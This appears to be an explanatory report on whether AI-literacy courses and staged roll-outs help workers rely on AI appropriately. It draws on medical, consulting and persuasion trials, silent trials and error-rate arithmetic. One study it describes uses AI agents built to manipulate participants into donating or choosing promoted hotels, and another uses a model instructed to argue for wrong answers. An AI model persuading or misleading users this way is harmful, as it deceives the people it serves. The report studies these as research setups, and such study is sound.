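In the access trial, GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so those doctors often failed to benefit from its knowledge. Yet LUMS reports that physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed. A doctor who copied every answer would have scored higher on average but done worse in those cases. A good course would help doctors distinguish them from cases where the AI does better, but the trial can't show whether this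 one did.

### Summaries that confuse access with training

*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, which announces a talk by Qazi, the trials' lead researcher, misdescribes both trials. It says that an AI literacy course improved diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points in the first trial, but that gain came from access to GPT-4o. It also says that wrong advice in the second trial reduced accuracy by 14 points compared with "unassisted physicians", but the doctors in the comparison group also had GPT-4o's advice.

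The mistake can also make training look worse than the evidence justifies. In the newsletter *AI-Rx*, Patel attributes the 14-point drop to "AI exposure" and concludes that automation bias isn't an education problem. But both groups had been exposed to AI, so the drop came from the errors. Without good reason, an employer might buy a course in the hope of gaining 27.5 points after reading only the talk announcement, or cancel it after reading only the newsletter.

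The preprint of the access trial states its comparison correctly but presents the result as support for the "critical need for AI education". The result would fit equally well with the course having added nothing, because untrained doctors might have gained just as much from GPT-4o.

Another way to estimate the effect of training is to compare the access trial with one that did not test training. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, and Sánchez gives the adjusted difference as 2 points. If access raised scores by 2 points there and by 27.5 points among the trained doctors in Pakistan, the course might seem to have added about 25 points.

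But the doctors without AI scored 74% in one trial and 43% in the Pakistani one, so the Pakistani doctors had far more room to improve. Their cases may have been harder, the marking stricter, or the doctors less experienced with this kind of exercise. The trials also used different AI models. Any of these differences, as well as the training, could explain some or all of the 25 points.

### A prompting lesson for consultants

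*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues first released as a working paper in 2023, did randomly assign who received training. The researchers worked with Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, and tested 758 of its consultants. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering, which means writing instructions that get better output from a model. The overview used videos and documents to explain and illustrate effective ways to use GPT-4.

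About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 did them well. The others had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer.

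| | No AI | GPT-4 only | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand task: coherence of the answer | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, the overview improved the quality of the work. The gain was small compared with the effect of having GPT-4 at all, but it was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014), so the consultants did learn something useful from the overview.

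On the brand task, consultants with the overview were right less often than those who had only GPT-4, but it is uncertain whether the overview made them worse. With 125 consultants in the first group and 119 in the second, a simple test of the two percentages gives p = 0.08, so a gap at least this large would arise about 8% of the time even if the overview had no effect. The results are much better evidence that the overview failed to protect consultants than that it harmed them.

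Coherence scores rose from left to right in the table, while the share of correct answers fell. A partner reading the memos might well have preferred the ones from consultants who had taken the lesson. An employer who judges a course by how professional the work looks afterwards could therefore wrongly conclude that the course helped.

The lesson taught people how to get more from the tool, not when to reject it. Many workplace courses also emphasize productivity. The consultants used a version of GPT-4 from April 2023, and a current model might solve the brand task. But a better model would still fail at other tasks, and an employee who has learned to write good prompts would still need to notice which ones.

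### Short lessons on how models work

Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied whether short lessons about the technology itself change how people without technical training rely on a model. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a paper on how people judge their own competence, cites their work as evidence that AI literacy affects trust and reliance. But a change in reliance can be good or bad. In the invented office, the suspicious course changed reliance a great deal, and staff got more questions wrong after it.

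Researchers typically evaluate tools for teaching AI literacy only by how literate people say they are, according to Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026). Their study, *Train Yourself as an LLM*, went beyond self-reports to evaluate LLMimic, a lesson of about 15 minutes that puts the learner in the position of a language model during training. Learners first predict the next piece of text, then imitate good answers to questions, then pick the better of two acceptable responses. A score on the screen shows whether each choice has made them a better model. The lesson also includes examples of stereotypes, manipulation and emotional appeals.

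The analysis included 274 adults from the recruitment website Prolific, 141 of whom took this lesson. The other 133 watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then dealt with one of three AI agents:

- one asked for a donation to a children's charity
- one tried to get money for no particular cause
- one helped to book a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "Featured".

Participants who had taken the lesson rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 in the video group. Their odds of paying or choosing a promoted hotel were also 42% lower (p = 0.045), which means a smaller percentage reduction in the probability. In the video group, 32.4% of people paid the agent that had no cause. If the average effect applied there, the lesson would have reduced this to about 22%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1% to a 66% reduction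 in the odds.

The lesson seems to have made people harder to persuade in general, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it worked against legitimate requests as well as manipulative ones. They see some signs of better judgement, since people who took the lesson rated the hotel agent as more truthful than the video group did. But the lesson group was still less likely to follow the agent's suggestions. The experiment can't show whether this was a mistake, because neither refusing to donate nor choosing another hotel is a wrong answer. It measures resistance to persuasion, which only partly overlaps with resistance to error. Participants also knew the money wasn't real.

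The researchers also tested whether the lesson had changed behaviour by raising AI literacy, which they measured with a knowledge questionnaire. If it had, people with higher scores should have been harder to persuade, but the scores were almost unrelated to what people did. Trust didn't explain the effect either, because trust fell by similar amounts in both groups. An employer who gave staff the same questionnaire after a course would learn very little about which of them would resist a persuasive AI.

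### A pilot with medical students

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) piloted a lesson for second-year medical students who had not begun their hospital placements. The students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked on a patient's case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using the AI, and rated how much it had influenced them.

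Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the AI, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. The students who had been least accurate without it gained the most, though they also had the most room to improve. Among those whose accuracy changed, more than a quarter got worse, even though they had just attended a lecture on the AI's limitations.

Every student in the pilot attended the lecture, and the before-and-after comparison concerns the AI rather than the lecture, so the pilot tests teaching no better than the Lahore trials do. It also used only one case.

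Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students did not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence, because students who improved and students who got worse both gave higher ratings than those who did not change. But the students rated how much the AI had influenced them, not whether it had helped, so a student whom the AI had misled would be correct to call it influential. A better question would be "Do you think your second ranking is more accurate than your first?" The researchers could then compare the answers with the scores.

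The researchers recommend a teacher-led discussion after the exercise. This fits the evidence from practice with failures, where people seemed to learn more when they found out which wrong advice they had accepted. Without that discussion, the 26 students who got worse could have left believing the AI had helped them.

### Why knowledge may not change behaviour

In an online experiment reported in *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people accepted an incorrect recommendation even though most could do the task correctly without help and they were shown that the system had very low confidence in its answer. The scenarios had no real consequences, so people may have taken less care than they would at work. Still, teaching these participants what a confidence score means would not have helped, because they already had the expertise to understand it.

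One possible reason for this gap between knowledge and behaviour is that a course raises people's confidence faster than their skill. Someone who has spent 20 hours learning to evaluate AI output may feel able to spot an error at a glance, and so look less carefully. *Knowing About Knowing* supports part of this idea, arguing that overestimating one's own competence can get in the way of appropriate reliance. The consultants' results would also fit, since those who had the overview spent the least time on the brand task and were wrong most often.

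However, nobody measured the consultants' confidence. They may have finished sooner because better prompts gave them a usable draft faster. In the role-play experiment, people's ratings of their own literacy rose but their trust in AI fell, which one wouldn't expect if the lesson had made them complacent. The explanation is plausible but almost untested. An employer could test it by asking staff, before and after a course, how many of ten planted errors they expect to find, and then counting how many they find. If they expect five and find four before the course, then expect eight and find five after it, their skill has improved but their overconfidence has grown from one error to three.

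Another explanation is that general courses don't prepare people to spot specific errors. A doctor may remember from a lecture that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, and still not notice that the diagnosis on her screen ignores a drug the patient started last week. The flawed-advice trial is consistent with this, since its doctors had taken a general course and the errors were details in particular medical cases. By contrast, the role-play lesson included examples of persuasion, and people who took it were then harder to persuade. The consultants learned about prompts, and their work improved where good prompts were enough.

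In these three experiments, people improved mainly at what the lesson covered. Similarly, students in the spacecraft simulation got better only at catching the kind of failure they had practised. But matching the lesson to the error isn't always enough, since the lessons on GPT-3.5's weak exam subjects did not improve people's final answers.

Time pressure could also have led doctors in the flawed-advice trial to accept recommendations without checking them, since they had 75 minutes for six cases. The timings from the access trial make this less likely. Doctors there had the same limit and spent an average of about 10 minutes per case, with or without GPT-4o. At that pace, six cases take an hour, so most doctors probably had time left. Those in the flawed-advice trial may have worked at a different pace.

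Lack of time does not explain these results well. The consultants who used GPT-4 finished well before those who did not, even though their performance could affect their annual bonus and supervisors would hear about the best 20%. MIT Sloan reports Dell'Acqua's view that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI.

The effort of checking may matter more than the time available. Sánchez hypothesizes that a radiologist can easily check a mark on a scan by looking at the marked area, while checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. If he is right, people taught to "verify the output" have to do the whole job again, and most will do that only when they already suspect a problem. But effort can't be the whole explanation, because the participants in *Misplaced Trust* followed the wrong recommendation even though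 they had a warning sign in front of them that took almost no effort to use.

The Lahore group has since tested prompting doctors when they make a decision, instead of relying on them to remember a lesson.

### A trial that would show what a course adds

A trial of a course has to include people who haven't taken it. The most informative version randomises both the course and access to the AI, which produces four groups. The scores below are invented.

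| | Without AI | With AI | Value of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Course | 51% | 72% | 21 points |

The course raises scores by 7 points among people who use the AI and by 1 point among people who don't, perhaps because they learned to check their work more carefully in general. It therefore increases the benefit of AI access by 6 points. The Lahore access trial had only the two groups in the bottom row, so it could measure the 21-point benefit of access but not how much of it depended on the course. An employer whose staff already use AI can leave out the groups without it and compare the two scores in the "With AI" column.

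The trial should measure over-reliance and under-reliance as well as average scores. Participants should answer before and after they see the AI's advice, and the wrong advice should be errors the tool has really made. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know who took the course.

The trial also needs to be larger than most of those so far. Suppose untrained staff accept 40% of wrong outputs, and a course would be worth its cost if it reduced this to 30%. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of wrong outputs each group must judge is about:

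7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353

This assumes every decision is independent. In practice, a person who accepts one wrong output is more likely to accept the next. If each person judges ten wrong outputs and their decisions have a correlation of 0.2, the number of decisions needed in each group rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 990, or about 100 people. The flawed-advice trial had 22 people in each group, which was enough to detect the large effect of wrong advice but would probably be too few to detect the smaller effect of a course.

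In the role-play experiment, people met the persuasive agent in the same session as the lesson, while the lesson was still fresh. A course that takes 20 hours of working time should still have an effect a few months later, so the trial should test people soon after the course and again after about three months, with new tasks each time.

Comparing trained staff with untrained staff doesn't show whether the lectures helped. People on a 20-hour course spend some of that time using the tool, and they might have learned as much by practising on their own. An employer with enough staff can add a third group that spends the same number of hours using the tool on old work and can check the correct answers afterwards. If that group does as well as the course group, the employer can drop the lectures.

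A company with 200 or more employees could run the basic version without refusing anyone training. Courses usually have limited places, so some people have to wait anyway, and the company only needs to choose at random who goes first. It should assign whole teams instead of individuals, because people who have taken a course tell their colleagues about it. Assigning teams makes the comparison less precise, so the trial needs more people. Smaller firms could run the trial together if they use the same tool for similar work, such as several accountancy practices that all use one assistant to draft client letters.

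## Starting with low-stakes tasks and widening use in stages

Staff can also learn about a tool's errors on real work through a graduated introduction, which starts with tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, and widens use as evidence accumulates. Suppose a building-supplies firm gets an assistant that drafts price quotes. Sales staff first use it for standard catalogue orders, where a wrong price might cost $200. They notice that it sometimes applies a discount to the delivery charge, and learn to check that line. Some months later they start using it for custom orders, where a wrong price might cost $5,000.

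Staging works only if staff find out about the tool's errors and then rely on it less where it makes them. What they learn also has to hold for the bigger orders. The evidence for staging is indirect. Researchers have tested parts of this process separately, but none of the studies described here compared staff who started in stages with similar staff who used the tool for everything from the first day.

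### Four experiments on an assistant's track record

Jones and colleagues tested whether people adjust to an assistant that has been right or wrong in earlier conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The instructions said that the adviser might not always be correct.

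The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. Over the first four conversations it built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with the rest. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

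| Experiment | Did participants learn the right answers? | Switched after four right answers | Switched after two right, two wrong | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 420 students (conversations) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: 420 students (conversations) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
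| 4: 263 adults (AI adviser) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: 263 adults (human adviser) | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student had been unsure about. Students who learned the right answer after each conversation followed an assistant with a bad record less often than one with a good record, while those who never learned the right answers followed both about equally often.

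The third experiment repeated the comparison with students randomly assigned to get feedback or not. It was also a harder test of the assistant's influence, because the last question was the one each student had been most confidently right about. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so students who switched gave up a correct answer they had been, on average, 95% sure of. With feedback, the assistant's record made a large difference. Without feedback, students followed the assistant with the bad record slightly more often (48% versus 38%), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

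Some students in this experiment saw only a one-line hint, such as "The correct answer is A", instead of having a conversation. Fewer of them switched, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from an assistant that had always been right and 6% followed one from an assistant that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with other participants who also argued for an assigned answer. Everyone received feedback. A good record helped the AI advisers much more than the human ones, perhaps because the human advisers often gave poor explanations even when arguing for the right answer.

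An assistant that is always wrong is unrealistic, and office assistants aren't usually told to mislead. The participants also earned nothing extra for being right. But the main finding is fairly solid, because it appeared both when the researchers compared the first two experiments and when they assigned feedback at random in the third.

### Cheap tasks teach only if someone checks the answers

These results weaken the simplest argument for introducing a tool in stages, which is that people will get to know it by using it. The students who had no feedback also used the assistant repeatedly, but they learned nothing that changed how they treated its next answer. A low-stakes task therefore prepares staff for more serious work only if somebody checks the answer.

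Many of the tasks that employers suggest for beginners make it hard for staff to tell when the AI is wrong. A team might start by asking an assistant for workshop ideas or a friendlier version of an email. Mistakes in these tasks do little harm, but there is often no right answer to compare the output with, and nobody has much reason to look for one. Standard price quotes are a better choice because staff can check each one against the price list. Redoing old work is better still if the firm has kept the correct results.

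It also isn't enough for staff to suspect an error. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback who disagreed with the assistant accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Yet in the last conversation they relied as much on an assistant with a bad record as on one with a good record. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable. A salesperson who corrects an odd-looking price may likewise learn nothing about the assistant's reliability unless a colleague confirms that it was wrong.

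With good information, people can learn unusual patterns. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly used an AI's displayed confidence score to predict whether its answer was correct. They improved over time even when higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong.

Feedback can also make people overreact. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that feedback generally raised trust and performance over time. But when people followed the AI and it did worse than they would have, they trusted it less and performed worse on the next task. That analysis was exploratory, but it would still be sensible for a manager who reports an error to add how many of the last 50 quotes were right.

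### What a perfect start does to trust

In the fourth experiment, people adopted the AI adviser's answer in 83% of their first disagreements with it, before it had any track record. After four right answers the figure was 90%, which was not a statistically significant increase. In a fairer comparison, where the adviser was right equally often in both conversations, the figure rose from 74% to 90%, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the data. Either way, most people trusted the adviser from the start, so early tasks are probably more useful for showing staff where it fails than for winning their trust.

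A tool that makes no mistakes on the early tasks can't do this. In the third experiment, two thirds of the students who had seen the assistant proved right four times let it talk them out of a correct answer. Only 38% did so when it had been right just as often but they hadn't been told. It was reasonable to trust an adviser with a perfect record, but it covered only four questions. If the quoting assistant handles every standard order correctly, sales staff may reach their first custom order with the same confidence.

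Custom orders may also be harder. AI systems can do well on one task and badly on another that looks similar, so a good record on catalogue orders is weak evidence that a system will handle an order with three suppliers and a negotiated discount. One solution is to include some old custom orders as practice from the beginning, so that staff see the harder cases while mistakes do no harm.

### First impressions and the order of errors

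The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape their later behaviour. If so, it matters how early the tool makes its first mistakes.

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, had people review 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, each with a name supposedly given by an AI. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Half the participants saw all the right ones first, and half saw all the wrong ones first. All participants rated their trust in the AI after every five pictures. The analysis included 111 people, about half of whom had studied entomology for at least a year.

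For the people with this training, the order made a large difference. Those who saw the right names first started with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared, and 21 of 28 described this change afterwards. Those who saw the errors first started with low trust and mostly kept it low, even though the AI then got 19 names right in a row. Only 8 of 27 said their trust had risen, while 11 said they had never trusted the system. One wrote that its accuracy had improved, "but by then I distrusted the system's [outputs]".

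The order made no significant difference to the novices. In both cases they trusted the AI too much and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they couldn't tell which names were wrong, even when the errors came early. This agrees with the experiments on feedback.

The experiment measured what people said about their trust, not whether they used the AI's answers. An earlier experiment by Nourani and other colleagues measured performance. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of research on AI systems that explain their output, people who first saw the system's strengths made significantly more errors because they relied on it too much. People who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

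Two other experiments used a single mistake, which is closer to what staff would see from a decent tool, but their findings on when a mistake does more damage seem to conflict. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it recovered too. Late errors did less damage, perhaps because people had already seen the algorithm perform well.

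Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* that late errors hurt trust most. They asked 364 people to act as military operators or social media moderators and showed each person 14 images that an AI had classified. Most participants saw one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last. The differences were clear only in the military setting.

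The disagreement may come from when people gave their ratings. Freel and colleagues asked for them once, at the end, so a late error was still fresh and the AI had no chance to recover. An employer who surveys staff the day after the AI makes a bad mistake would have the same problem.

These findings give no strong reason to hide errors from beginners or to show them a great many. In the spacecraft simulation, one wrong diagnosis at the start made students better at catching a later one, and they continued to use the aid. The entomologists who gave up on the AI had seen 21 errors in a row. Nourani and colleagues suggest showing new users examples of both right and wrong output at the beginning, so that the first outputs they see aren't unrepresentative by chance, but they did not test this. They add that someone also has to explain the errors to novices.

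### How much a clean record proves

Managers who widen the use of a tool often do so because nothing has gone wrong yet. How much this proves depends on how many tasks they have checked. If a tool's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For all but very small n, that rate is close to a simple fraction:

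upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Tasks checked, with no errors | The true error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |

Completing 30 tasks without an error is compatible with an error rate of one in ten, so someone who has used an assistant once each workday for six weeks without a problem may feel they know it better than they do.

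The formula assumes that the checks catch every error. If reviewers catch only 60%, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (0.6 × n), or 5 ÷ n, so after 300 apparently clean tasks the error rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. The tasks also have to be fairly independent, because the firm learns little more from thirty quotes for the same customer and product than from one.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of task in the sample. If one quote in a hundred is for a custom order, a clean run of 300 quotes includes only about three custom orders. The rough formula doesn't work for such a small number, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 63% on the error rate for custom orders. The firm would know that the assistant is good at standard quotes, but it would know almost nothing about how the assistant handles the orders that could cost the most.

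### What a missed error costs

How much evidence the firm needs depends on how much damage an error would do. The expected loss for each task is:

error rate × share of errors that staff miss × cost of a missed error

If the assistant gets 2% of quotes wrong and staff miss 40% of those errors, the expected loss is $40 on a custom order (2% × 40% × $5,000) and $1.60 on a standard order (2% × 40% × $200).

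The same calculation shows where extra checking is worthwhile. Suppose a second look costs $2 in wages and halves the share of errors that staff miss. It saves $20 on a custom order but only 80 cents on a standard one, so the firm should pay for it on custom orders and probably not on standard ones.

Combining the two formulas gives the number of clean tasks a firm should see before it relaxes its checks:

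clean tasks needed ≈ 3 × share missed × cost of a missed error ÷ acceptable loss per task

If the firm will accept an expected loss of $5 per quote, it needs about 48 error-free standard quotes before it stops checking them, but 1,200 error-free custom ones. At one custom order a week, that would take 23 years, so staff should keep checking every custom quote. A staged introduction can stop short of handing everything to the tool, and usually should when tasks are rare and mistakes are expensive.

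An average can also hide a loss the firm couldn't survive. If one wrong quote in a thousand could bankrupt it, the risk is unacceptable even if the expected loss per quote looks acceptable.

### Running the tool in parallel

A cautious first stage is to run the tool on real work without acting on its output. Hospitals call this a silent trial or shadow mode. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, the system runs alongside normal care, but its results don't enter the medical record or influence decisions. The main advantage of a silent trial over a test on old cases is that the system works with the cases, equipment and routines it would meet in actual use.

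*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The team had built a model to predict, from ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys, which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.90 on images held back from the original data.

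From August to December 2020, the team ran the model on new patients while the doctors treated them as usual without seeing the predictions. Its score fell to 0.50. At the chosen threshold, it labelled every kidney as obstructed, including all 387 that were not.

The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, and the images looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs first, the score rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where two versions scored 0.91 and 0.92.

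Despite those scores, a doctor couldn't act on every warning. The version that scored 0.91 caught 97% of obstructed kidneys but cleared only 54% of the others. Only 75 of the 711 kidneys had an obstruction, so about four out of five warnings would have been false. The team set a low threshold because missing an obstruction is worse than raising a false alarm. Doctors need to know this before using the model, or they may conclude from the first few false alarms that it doesn't work.

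Such a dramatic failure may be unusual. *DEPLOYR* reports silent trials of 12 laboratory prediction models. Their AUROC was generally several percentage points lower on live data than on past data. It recommends using the silent results to make the final decision on whether to introduce a model.

An office can copy the method by having sales staff write their quotes as usual while the assistant drafts the same quotes without showing them to staff. A manager then compares the two sets each week. The drafts stay hidden because people who see an answer first may shift their own towards it. For the same reason, the London children's hospital in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* hid a model's predictions of how long patients would stay from clinicians. It stored these predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months.

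The comparison should cover workload as well as accuracy. Before running silent trials, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation estimates how many alerts a model will produce per shift and how long each will take to evaluate, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*. A quoting assistant that saves five minutes of typing but needs six minutes of checking isn't worth introducing, however accurate it is.

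The organisation learns about the tool from a silent trial, but staff don't, because they never see the output. Before the next stage, the manager should show them a representative sample of the hidden drafts, with the wrong ones marked and explained. This would also give them the balanced first impression that Nourani and colleagues recommend.

### Checking everything, then a sample

The next stages let staff use the output and gradually reduce the checking. For the quoting assistant, a plan might look like this:

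| Stage | How the firm uses the assistant | When to move up | When to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Staff write every quote themselves, and a manager compares it with the hidden draft | At most 6 errors in 300 standard quotes | Not applicable |
| Full checking | Staff check every line of a draft before sending it, and the manager checks again and tells them what they missed | Staff have caught at least 8 of the last 10 wrong drafts and rarely reject right ones | The error rate rises above 4%, or a new kind of serious error appears |
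| Sampled checking | Staff send standard quotes after a quick look, and the manager checks a random tenth in full | Custom orders stay at full checking | The manager finds two errors of the same kind in a month |

Six errors in 300 is an error rate of 2%, though the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Even at 4%, if staff miss 40% of the errors, the expected loss on a standard quote is $3.20, below the firm's limit of $5.

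The second stage can't be very short, because at 100 quotes a week and an error rate of 2%, ten wrong drafts take about five weeks to appear. It is also the only stage in which staff regularly see mistakes and find out which ones they missed. The firm shouldn't end it early just because the assistant seems to be doing well, since people tend to check less at that point.

Sampling finds problems more slowly than checking every quote. If the assistant's error rate jumps to 10% and the manager checks ten quotes a week, she has a 65% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and an 88% chance by the end of the second. She can improve on this by checking all of that week's quotes whenever she finds an error in the sample.

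*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, a review of AI agents in laboratory medicine, recommends a similar path. It suggests a silent period, followed by a pilot in which the agent has limited permissions and a person explicitly approves its actions. The organisation then keeps monitoring error rates and how often people approve. The approval rate is hard to interpret by itself. If sales staff approve 99% of an assistant's drafts, up from 90% a month earlier, the assistant may have improved or the staff may have stopped reading the drafts.

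### Restarting after a change

A track record applies to only one version of a tool. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises considering a new validation after a change to the model, its instructions, its sources of information or its permissions. Even small changes can matter. In the Toronto trial, a different file format made a good model useless, and a new layout for the price list could do the same to the building-supplies firm's tool.

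A restart needn't take as long as the first introduction, because the firm can rerun its 300 saved quotes in a day. If the new version passes, staff return to full checking for a few weeks, because it may make mistakes on current orders that the saved quotes didn't reveal. If it fails, staff go back to writing quotes themselves while the manager looks for the cause.

The firm can go back only if staff still know how to do the work. The pathology review recommends a tested fallback, which for this firm means having someone occasionally price an order by hand. A salesperson who hasn't done so for a year may struggle when the assistant fails, and she will also be worse at noticing when a draft is wrong.

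## Supporting checks after training ends

After some months, sales staff at the building-supplies firm give most standard quotes only a quick look before sending them. If the assistant gets 2% of them wrong and a proper check takes two minutes, a salesperson has to do about 50 checks, taking 100 minutes, to find one error. Skipping a check saves her two minutes today, while the consequences of a missed error come later and may fall on a colleague. If the assistant improves, she has even less reason to do the checks she learned in training.

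*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, also describes how people trust an accurate system more and so check its output less critically. Checks that are hard to carry out make this worse. A rising workload may too, but the evidence on time pressure is mixed. In one experiment it describes, people with less time for their final decision stayed closer to the AI's suggestion, but they resisted it better on tasks that required more reasoning. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, also suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on the task.

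An employer can repeat the training, or change the work so that checking depends less on memory and willpower.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

One check hides the AI's answer until the user has given their own. For example, a salesperson pricing a custom order types in a rough total before she sees the assistant's quote. If she estimated $6,000 and the quote is $4,300, she has a reason to look for the cause of the difference. If she had seen $4,300 first, it might have seemed about right.

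People seem to defer more to an AI when they see its suggestion before forming their own judgement. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti review, people who saw the suggestion first were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, quotes a researcher who found the same tendency among laypeople and physicians. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first.

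But answering first can make people too attached to their own answer. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when the AI's recommendation came first, even though wrong recommendations misled them more. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if they arrived before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. Answering first therefore suits tasks where staff are about as good as the AI, or where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. If the AI is far better than its users, answering first could make the final results worse.

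Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion is one of several devices that make people stop and think, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in 2021. One made people answer first, another made them wait for the AI's suggestion, and the third showed the suggestion only on request. According to Romeo and Conti, people with these devices did about as well as people with simple explanations when the AI was right, and followed it significantly less often when it was wrong. But they found the devices more demanding and preferred the explanations, so an employer who lets staff choose the design might not get the one that works best.

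In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis also list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, along with getting a second opinion. But only one to three experiments support each method, and 20 of the 22 tested novices. Someone who has to enter an estimate 20 times a day may also start typing any number just to close the box.

If an estimate takes three minutes and the firm sends 100 quotes a week, staff spend five hours a week on work the assistant was supposed to save them. The firm could require estimates only for custom orders and a random tenth of standard ones. It would also have a record of what staff thought before they saw the AI's answer, which it needs to measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

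Before reading a long AI draft, staff can usually write down the few facts that matter most, even though there is no single answer to commit to. For example, a buyer could find the price and notice period in a contract and write them down before opening an AI summary of it.

### Why explanations often fail to help

Developers often try to help users by having the AI explain its answer. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable, but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. The studies they review suggest this is because complex explanations take effort to follow, while very simple ones leave out what users need to notice a mistake. Offering several kinds of explanation did not significantly help people detect wrong recommendations either.

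An explanation can also misdirect attention. In one study, radiologists saw heatmaps that coloured the areas of a scan that had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, radiologists tended to diagnose disease that wasn't there, probably because they concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. The overall differences between the groups were not significant, so this is only weak evidence of harm.

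An explanation is most useful if it makes the answer quicker to check. If an AI tells a buyer that a contract's notice period is 30 days and cites "Clause 14.2 on page 9", she can look it up in less than a minute. A paragraph about why the period is probably 30 days gives her more to read but may contain nothing that could reveal a mistake.

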